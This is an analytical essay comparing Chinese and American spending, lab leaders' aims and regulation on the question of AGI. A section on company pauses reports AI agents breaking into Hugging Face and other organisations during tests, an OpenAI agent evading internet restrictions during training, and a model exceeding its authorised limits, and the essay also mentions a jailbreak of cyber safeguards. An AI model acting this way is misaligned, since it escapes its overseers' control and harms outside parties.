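Building AGI takes money for chips, electricity and salaries, so spending is better evidence of what people want than a speech or an engineering degree. Several Chinese companies say they are building AGI and have sharply increased their budgets, while the state has put most of its effort into making chips and spreading the use of AI.

### A believer and a sceptic

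In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a sceptic. Much of their argument is about money. The believer points out that within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The believer also cites a promise by Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten years. The Bank of China had announced a trillion yuan for AI over five years, and the economic planners, the science and industry ministries and most of the big technology companies had sent people to the launch of the bank's plan.

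Sceptics answer that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. Liang's talk with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which then promised AI+, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. The bank's trillion yuan also had to cover robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and Chinese state banks prefer mature technology to speculative research. Private investors weren't much bolder. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion when OpenAI was worth $300 billion.

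ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic. It was firmest on government policy, where it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon and no central effort to build it. It thought the believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had changed the discussion of AGI. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu, for example, had called AGI advocates "delusional", but by February 2025 he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

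ChinaTalk also warned that its verdict could go out of date. It said it would watch for the government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. Investors have since moved somewhat in that direction, but the government much less so.

### The sums on a yearly basis

The announcements cover different periods, so annual figures are easier to compare. Alibaba's 380 billion yuan was worth about $52.4 billion, or $17.5 billion a year for three years. The Bank of China's trillion yuan was worth $140 billion, or $28 billion a year for five years. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund was worth $47 billion, or $9.4 billion a year if we assume it is spread over five years. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026 alone, according to Business Standard's April report, *Alphabet,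 Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

| Spender | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, plan of 2025 | $52.4 billion | 3 | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China, programme of 2025 | $140 billion | 5 | $28 billion |
| State chip fund, third round | $47 billion | 5 (assumed) | $9.4 billion |
| Four American companies, plan for 2026 | $725 billion | 1 | $725 billion |

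The three Chinese commitments add up to about $55 billion a year, so the four American companies planned to spend 13 times as much. This comparison is unfair to China because it leaves out big spenders such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and compares Chinese plans from early 2025 with American plans from 2026. However, it may count some Chinese money twice, since Alibaba could borrow from the Bank of China to build the data centres in its own plan.

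*Examining China's AI Financing*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in September 2026, provides a fairer comparison. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 and about 17% of the roughly $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. It expects the Chinese figure to reach $193 billion in 2027.

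Alibaba is well ahead of its plan. It spent 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in the three months to September, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. At that rate it would spend $30 billion a year. In August its chief executive, Eddie Wu, was preparing to spend well over the planned 380 billion yuan (NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's Profit Dives 75% After Amping Up AI Spending*). But Amazon, which is in the same two businesses, spent $75.8 billion in the same three months, ten times as much (*Financial Times*, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*).

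ByteDance seems to have raised its budget faster than any other company, though outsiders don't know by how much. In May 2026 The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* put ByteDance's planned spending for the year at over 200 billion yuan. That month, people familiar with the company said it was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027 (The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*; the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars).

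Chinese companies are also smaller, so their spending looks closer to the Americans' when measured against their revenue. According to figures from the investment bank Jefferies, reported by the Chinese financial news site JRJ, Chinese cloud companies' capital spending was 111% of their cloud revenue in the year to June 2026, against 119% for their American counterparts. In the second quarter alone, the Chinese ratio was higher, at 176% against 130%. On this measure, the leaders of China's big technology companies are betting about as heavily on AI as the Americans are.

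Companies that spend heavily on AI may not be betting on AGI. Jefferies points out that companies such as Tencent can earn back their spending through better-targeted advertisements, better shopping recommendations and cheaper internal research. Much American spending also serves customers who want today's AI, and Mark Zuckerberg admitted to analysts in April that Meta had no "very precise plan" for its AI products. The same data centre can serve shopping recommendations and train a frontier model, so its cost doesn't show which use its owner intended.

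Investment in the laboratories is better evidence of interest in AGI, and the sceptic's figures for it are badly out of date. *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (The Straits Times) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in 2026, the largest private AI financing in Chinese history, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. By October it was seeking at least $12 billion more with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Private investment in AI is still far larger in the United States. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) puts the American total for 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion.

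### What the heads of the laboratories want

Liang has been the most consistent. "Our destination is AGI," he said before DeepSeek was famous abroad or had outside investors to persuade. In 2026 he told potential investors that long-term AGI came before maximum profit, and that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open (The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). His remarks to investors come from a transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, although an institution involved in the investment verified it for a Chinese newspaper, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) supports the transcript, as it also describes Liang repeatedly stressing AGI to investors that May.

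Founders usually promise investors large profits, so Liang's remarks are fairly credible. He also led the funding round himself and kept control of the company, which protects him if the investors lose patience. His employees seem to share the goal. In November, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* quoted a DeepSeek engineer, who said the company had given away the software that runs its models so that AGI would come sooner.

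Eddie Wu's interest is more commercial. He has called AGI Alibaba's "ultimate goal" and defined it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. But he aims to quintuple Alibaba's revenue from cloud and AI to $100 billion over the next five years, and he could reach that by renting out computers for work unrelated to AGI.

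Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, once called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, he said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. According to ChinaTalk's translation of the talks, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot.

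Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), wants to build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, and then give it hands and feet. The machine would act and use the results to improve itself. He said this in an interview shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public, so he had a reason to sound visionary.

Robin Li of Baidu says today's best AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody knows yet how to reach it. Baidu still spends heavily on AI, so a large budget doesn't prove belief in AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave AGI to the Americans.

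Sources disagree about how typical the enthusiasts are. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as discussing AGI less than American ones do, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. Qian replies in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that this overlooks a growing number of companies and state-backed scientists who have made AGI an explicit goal. ByteDance calls models that simulate the physical world one pathway to AGI, and Ant Group described a "universal brain" for robots as a step towards it. But Qian also reports that many AI governance researchers in China still think only DeepSeek, and now perhaps Z.ai, are really pursuing AGI.

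Part of the disagreement is about what counts as developing AGI. Many American laboratories expect AI to reach AGI by writing the code for its own successors, perhaps within a few years. Chinese researchers more often expect it to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take much longer. Still, some Chinese laboratories are doing something close to the American method without calling it that. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, claimed that AI was generating 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had earlier reported a system that found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian concludes that observers should pay more attention to what these laboratories build than to whether they mention AGI.

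### The state's institutes in Beijing and Wuhan

There is no public evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, but the state funds institutes that say they are trying to build it. CSET identifies two large groups, one centred on the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Automation, and the other linking Peking University, Tsinghua University and Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing. Both have set up in the same development zone in Wuhan, where they test what they design in Beijing.

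In May 2021 the Academy's group announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform with Huawei and the zone's managers, and it later opened an institute with a planned staff of 200. The group's model, Zidong Taichu, handles text, images and sound. The Peking University group followed in November 2022 with Zhu as chief scientist. Its social simulator contains millions of artificial people, and officials could use it to monitor the movement of crowds while the AI learns from it. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, supports similar work in its guide for AGI projects.

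CSET's researchers see all this as the start of a national effort and call AGI China's "national goal". The evidence that the goal is national is thin. Where they first make the claim, their footnote cites DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier study of Chinese institutions doing AGI research, but no order or plan from the central government. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), published two months later by the consultancy Sinolytics, says that China has not officially made AGI a national goal.

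The computing power in Wuhan is also modest. The centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, roughly what a single Nvidia H100 chip does at the precision normally used for training. The centre therefore had the equivalent of about 400 H100s, if its managers measured capacity at the same precision. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 30,000 petaflops in 2025, the highest concentration of any Chinese city. That would equal about 30,000 H100s, less than a third of the 100,000 in one American cluster. Some of that capacity was for gene sequencing, aerospace and hundreds of local businesses.

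A small computing centre doesn't prove a small ambition, because Zhu's approach is meant to need little data and few chips. But the simulator would be useful to the government even if it never led to AGI, because the Party worries about unrest and could use the simulator to predict it. The institutes are evidence that the state will fund AGI research as one project among many, but it would surely give that research more than part of a city's computers if it expected AGI within a few years.

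Qian describes a bottom-up relationship in which state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as a contribution to AI+, and some of their ideas reach top leaders. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits both the institutes and the Five-Year Plan's instruction to "explore".

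### Unable or unwilling?

American export controls complicate all these comparisons, and Chinese engineers certainly feel short of chips. At the January summit Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing power might exceed China's by "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. (Lin resigned in March, as EqualOcean reported.)

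Lin's estimate is larger than the spending gap, which is a little under six to one (800 divided by 139). Chip quality explains some of the difference. *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that computing power from Chinese-made chips costs two to four times as much as from imported ones. If China bought only its own chips, the United States would be adding about 12 to 23 times as much computing power each year as China. The real gap in new capacity is probably smaller, because China also imports chips and builds data centres more cheaply.

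ChinaTalk's sceptic thinks the chip shortage is an excuse, because China added over a million AI chips in 2024. That was enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but the chips were scattered and often idle. Chips used in a training run must constantly exchange results over very fast links, so chips spread across twenty cities are of little use for training. The sceptic argues that nobody gathered them in one place because nobody with enough money believed in AGI.

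The sceptic's arithmetic overstates China's computing power. According to the same Taiwanese report, Huawei's servers produce a sixth to a third of the output of servers using the H800, a chip Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Not all of the million chips were that weak, but if they had been, they would have equalled 170,000 to 330,000 H800s, and one giant cluster would have needed 30% to 60% of the year's supply. China could have built it, but only by taking chips from many other users.

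Idle equipment doesn't prove a lack of interest either. Sinolytics blames mismatched power supplies, technical fragmentation and inefficient institutions for the problems of China's national computing network. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, calls the common belief that they stand empty a lazy assumption. Goldman Sachs did find in July 2026 that customers were slow to move into new data centres, but partly because they couldn't get chips. Idle chips would be better evidence of a lack of interest than data centres waiting for chips.

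A shortage of chips and a lack of interest would both leave China without giant clusters, but they should look different in other ways:

| What to look at | If Beijing wants AGI but lacks chips | If Beijing has little interest in AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets scarce chips | The state directs them to one or two laboratories | They go to whoever can pay, mostly to serve customers |
| Foreign chips on offer | The state lets laboratories buy all they can | The state limits imports that would hurt local chipmakers |
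| Money for laboratories | The state makes up any shortfall | Laboratories depend on investors and sales |

DeepSeek is the best test of whether the Chinese government is in a hurry to build AGI, because it is the most famous Chinese laboratory, openly aims to build AGI, and has a founder, Liang, who has met Xi. Liang told investors in 2026 that computing power was his biggest constraint, and that DeepSeek still had to build large clusters of its own. A government in a hurry would probably have given him the chips. Lin likewise said that serving customers used the vast majority of Alibaba's computing power, while American laboratories could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation of models.

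When the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. That decision could be consistent with expecting a long contest for AGI, but not with believing that AGI was a year or two away and that the first country to build it would win everything.

A shortage of chips seems to have held Chinese companies back. Tencent's spending fell in 2025 because it struggled to get chips, while Alibaba was less affected because it designs its own and has more data centres abroad. In 2026 domestic chip production rose, shipments of H200 chips began in August, and Rhodium expects the industry's spending for the year to double.

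A shortage of money at Chinese laboratories is better evidence of the government's priorities than a shortage of chips, because Beijing can tell a state bank to lend but can't make Nvidia sell chips. Stan quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending on infrastructure. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks finance will probably limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run. DeepSeek's record $7.4 billion is about a quarter of what the Bank of China programme was meant to provide each year.

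Rhodium expects that more aggressive state investment would still go mainly to chips, not to the laboratories. Someone who believes Chinese leaders are pursuing AGI could reasonably reply that giving a laboratory money for chips it can't buy makes no sense, and that a patient government would build the chip factories first. The laboratories' shortage of money is therefore moderate evidence against a rush to AGI, and weaker evidence against a slow, deliberate pursuit of it.

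The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for an American crash programme to reach AGI first, but it now describes the two countries as following "divergent national strategies". The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says the leading American laboratories are betting that superior hardware will produce transformative capabilities, and attributes China's different course partly to export controls.

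Export controls may have changed what Chinese scientists believe as well as what they can buy. Qian suggests that people who lack chips have a strong incentive to develop theories of AGI in which chips aren't decisive, and that China's factories make robots an attractive alternative. American laboratories, with plenty of chips and less manufacturing, have the opposite incentive. If so, some of China's apparent lack of interest in giant clusters could disappear once it had enough chips.

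Beijing's use of chips once they become plentiful would be the most informative evidence. If it gathered several hundred thousand of them for one laboratory, leaving cloud companies without enough for their paying customers, those who believe the state wants AGI would have been right. If the new chips kept going to cloud services, factories and phones, the shortage could no longer explain the absence of a central project.

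An earlier test may come from Washington's attempt in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Tencent and Alibaba have warned that the rule will slow their growth in AI. If it works, more companies will compete for the chips inside China, and Beijing will have to decide whether a laboratory that wants to develop AGI should get them before a company that wants to increase its sales.

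## Laws, licences and interventions that slowed AI

Both governments have slowed AI, though rarely because they feared AGI. Their measures are of three kinds, which people often confuse. Content controls restrict what a model may output, deployment limits restrict who may use it and when, and training limits cap how capable a system anyone may build. Only training limits would directly prevent AGI, because a laboratory could build it without releasing it. A country can regulate chatbots strictly and still have no training limits.

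### How a chatbot gets approved in China

China's internet regulator has kept a registry of algorithms since March 2022. It was designed for recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video, and companies had ten working days after launch to file a form. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued after ChatGPT appeared, require a security assessment and a filing for any generative service that could influence public opinion. This is formally the same procedure, but it is much stricter in practice.

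Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, pieced together how it worked from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024:

1. The company files its algorithm with the old registry, which is mostly a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company also needs a "large model" filing. It submits a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
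3. The company creates test accounts, so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before the public does. Some lawyers said outside agencies do this testing.
4. If the officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The regulator publishes the successful filing and stays in touch with the company after launch.

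The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, including who starts the second filing, and the procedure kept changing.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, who studies Chinese technology law, described it as registration, while Matt Sheehan thought officials had turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view. A company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck in repeated testing for a long time, during which it can't launch.

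The tests are mainly about content. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the standard that companies followed for these filings, lists 31 risks. It classes 29 of them as illegal or unhealthy information, such as attacks on the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is of this kind. They should also "exercise caution" towards AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and watch for AI that helps with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the standard covers these dangers in a single sentence and sets no test or threshold for them.

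Baidu's ERNIE Bot shows how long approval could take. Baidu presented it in March 2023, and its waiting list grew to about 1.2 million before the company stopped publishing the number, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). Baidu got approval on 30 August and opened the bot to the public the next day, five and a half months after the presentation. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists seven other organisations that opened their models at the same time, including ByteDance, Zhipu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

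Baidu spent most of that time waiting for rules to exist. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, and Baidu had its approval about two weeks later. The state delayed the product launch by several months, but this didn't stop development or noticeably delay research. Baidu announced a new version of the underlying model in June and was already building ERNIE into its search engine and other products, as Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023) describes.

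Approval has since become routine. The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It accepted 446 of them in 2025, more than one a day. Another 435 applications that run on an approved model needed only a lighter local registration.

The drafting history is the best evidence of what the rules were meant to control. The first draft, in April 2023, covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public. The final text dropped "develops" and exempted research that companies don't offer to the public, as PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains. Under the final rules, a Chinese laboratory could train a model far beyond today's best without filing anything,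 provided it kept the model away from the public. The Future of Privacy Forum also counts three articles in the final text that favour business, including one that encourages new uses in every industry.

### Frameworks, amendments and companions

Loss of control over AI gets more attention in non-binding documents. In September 2024 TC260, the committee that wrote the filing standard, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. It mentions the extreme possibility that AI could become self-aware and escape human control, in the same group of risks as data centres' electricity use and students losing their creativity. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says this first version worked more like a "declaration".

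The second version, from September 2025, is more serious. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, responds to the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models, and provides a rubric for grading risks. A state could use such grades to limit training by forbidding anything above a certain grade, but so far Beijing has not. The framework is good evidence that Chinese technical experts think about catastrophe, but weak evidence that the leadership would make sacrifices to avoid it.

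China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding but general. Under its article on AI, the state supports basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and will improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree describes the amendments as a foundation for AI governance. Nothing in the article itself slows AI development, though an agency could base stricter rules on the amendments.

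China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, came into force on 15 July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom human-like agents before then, the South China Morning Post reported. The December 2025 draft dealt largely with emotional dependence. It would have required providers to look for signs of addiction and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous chatting. These requirements limit products, and a company could comply with all of them while training a much more capable model.

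China actively enforces its rules on AI. In July its internet regulator announced that a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree. The same bulletin reports that the economic planning agency wants to speed up work on a national AI law, which the State Council had left out of its legislative plan for 2025. If China's leaders wanted to limit training, that law would be an obvious place to do it.

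### Keeping Chinese models at home

In July 2026, news reports said Beijing might restrict overseas access to Chinese companies' best AI models. Commerce ministry officials had spent a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting access to their models, including unreleased ones, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. They discussed both open and closed models, and whether to make stealing AI technology an offence under national security law. Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) adds that the ministry asked about stopping foreigners from downloading model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

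The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licences. The public could comment until 15 November.

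The ministry gave one reason that sounds like safety, which was to stop the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. But the proposal controls only the transfer of such systems abroad, and a government that feared what they might do would also worry about Chinese laboratories building them. Other moves that spring look like attempts to protect a national asset. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and in May Beijing tightened its scrutiny of overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

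Export limits are slightly better evidence for pursuit than for restraint, since a state guards what it thinks is valuable. They don't show that Beijing values AGI in particular, because the October proposal was part of a revision of the export catalogue covering 40 technologies, including some in solar power and biotechnology.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The Party has held back valuable industries before, although some Americans doubt that it would do the same to AI. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $37 billion, more than any other in history. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator ordered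 Chinese app stores to remove its app. The same month the government ordered companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of a large industry. In August it limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week.

During the crackdown, Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value, and no court or election stopped the government. If China's leaders decided AGI threatened their rule, they could presumably treat an AI laboratory as they treated the tutoring companies. But the crackdown was about monopoly, data, finance, the cost of raising children and entrepreneurs with too much influence, and officials did not think any of the companies was building something that might escape human control.

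China's leadership began to retreat from its crackdown on internet platforms in the spring of 2022, when growth was suffering under Covid lockdowns. The Politburo promised to finish the "rectification" of the platforms and support their healthy development. By the end of the year the leadership was asking the same companies to create jobs and compete abroad. When another regulator published strict draft rules on video games in December 2023, Tencent's shares fell 12% in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month.

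So Beijing will accept large losses for a political aim, but it becomes less willing when the whole economy is weak. Restraining AGI would be harder than restraining tutoring, because the leadership is relying on AI for future growth and China has foreign rivals in AI, which it didn't have in tutoring. A cap on the most advanced training might still do less economic damage than expected if factories and hospitals could keep adopting today's AI. The tutoring crackdown doesn't show whether the Party would distinguish between limiting advanced training and limiting AI as a whole in time.

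### American states and the federal government

The most detailed American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026.

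California's law applies to very large training runs, those that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. But it only requires developers to explain what they are doing, and doesn't limit what they can train.

California came closer to regulating training in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. In effect, he preferred to regulate uses, as Beijing did when it removed "develops" from its rules.

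The Trump administration has opposed even disclosure rules. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Trump signed an order that December telling the attorney general to challenge such laws in court, and the Justice Department set up a task force to do so in January 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. The effort is still evidence of its attitude, because the rules it tried to remove barely slow anyone. The administration has wanted one national standard instead of fifty, which is a reasonable aim, but it tried to remove the state laws before any national standard existed.

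### Eighteen days in June

The same administration then made the most abrupt intervention of either government against a frontier model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

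The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a clear and fair law.

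The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions on these models the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June they relaxed the controls on Fable. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to let the authorities test its frontier models before release and to help write an industry standard for grading jailbreaks.

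The order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, so the government was not simply letting companies race. But the order targeted foreigners. A government worried that Mythos might escape control would have had no reason to let Americans keep it, and the order left Anthropic free to train a stronger successor. Officials may also have had a grudge against the company, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

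The episode shows that fear of misuse can override the administration's dislike of regulation. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) notes that, just before it, Trump had signed an executive order that only asked companies to share models with strong cyber abilities up to 30 days before wider release. One frightening demonstration was apparently enough to move the administration from that request to a ban.

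### The pauses that companies chose

AI companies themselves made the clearest interruptions to training in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

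On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

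These pauses were costly because both companies were competing for customers and investors. But they were short or could be reversed at any time, and the companies alone decided when the danger had passed. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

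No Chinese laboratory has publicly announced a comparable pause. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), did sign international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep severe risks below an acceptable level. It has not said that any of its models reached that point.

This silence is hard to interpret. Chinese laboratories may have been less careful, and Asia Society found in July that most of them treated safety as compliance with government rules. Some people at these companies argued that a shortage of chips makes this worse because it leads laboratories to use less computing power for testing. But the American pauses followed specific accidents with some of the most capable models in the world. Chinese laboratories had weaker models and may have had fewer accidents, or they may have had some and told only the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed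 their accidents partly because the accidents had harmed outsiders.

### Rules on training

No law in force in either country sets a limit on how capable an AI system a company may train.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on training more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | Content and public release | Controls the data; exempts unreleased research |
| China's safety framework, 2025 | Nothing, as it is voluntary | Advice |
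| China's rules on human-like AI, 2026 | Design of companion services | None |
| China's proposed export controls, 2026 | Transfer of technology abroad | None at home |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Secrecy about risks | Developers must publish plans |
| American order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use by foreign nationals | None |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Their own work | Stopped some training for weeks |

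The White House Accord also covers training, but it is voluntary and does not specify any capability at which work must stop. American export controls on chips probably slow large training runs more than any other government measure in the world, but they apply to other countries.

Neither government is restraining AGI at present, but that doesn't show whether either would do so later. A leadership that thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to limit it now, even if it would ban AGI once it looked close. The lack of a Chinese training limit is therefore better evidence of how urgent China's leaders consider the issue than of whether they would ultimately allow AGI. The lack of an American limit is harder to explain this way, because many Americans who make AI policy have heard from the companies themselves that AGI may be near. It suggests that the US government either doesn't believe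 the companies or is willing to take the risk.

China is better prepared than the United States to limit AI, if it ever wants to. Chinese officials already test models before release, send them back for changes and enforce the rules against thousands of products. To impose a limit, they would need to extend those checks to unreleased models and hire people who can test for more than forbidden answers. The US government has less capacity for testing and enforcement, though in June it had two models switched off in one evening.

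Regulators who check only released products would miss some of the most serious accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before there was a product for a regulator to inspect. China's exemption for unreleased research would have covered such a test, and in the United States OpenAI did not need permission to run it.

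## Public opinion in the two countries

Neither government limits how capable an AI system companies may train, but public pressure might one day make either do so. This seems more likely in the United States, because Americans report far less enthusiasm for AI than Chinese people do. However, most surveys measure attitudes to AI products or AI in general. Someone who likes AI products may still not trust the government to manage AI, or may oppose building AGI.

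### The same questions in both countries

The latest comparison comes from the 2026 AI Monitor, an annual online survey by the polling company Ipsos. In June, Malay Mail (2026) reported that 85% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The global average was 55%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it was 59% in the previous survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. The fall may not mean much, because the countries surveyed change from year to year.

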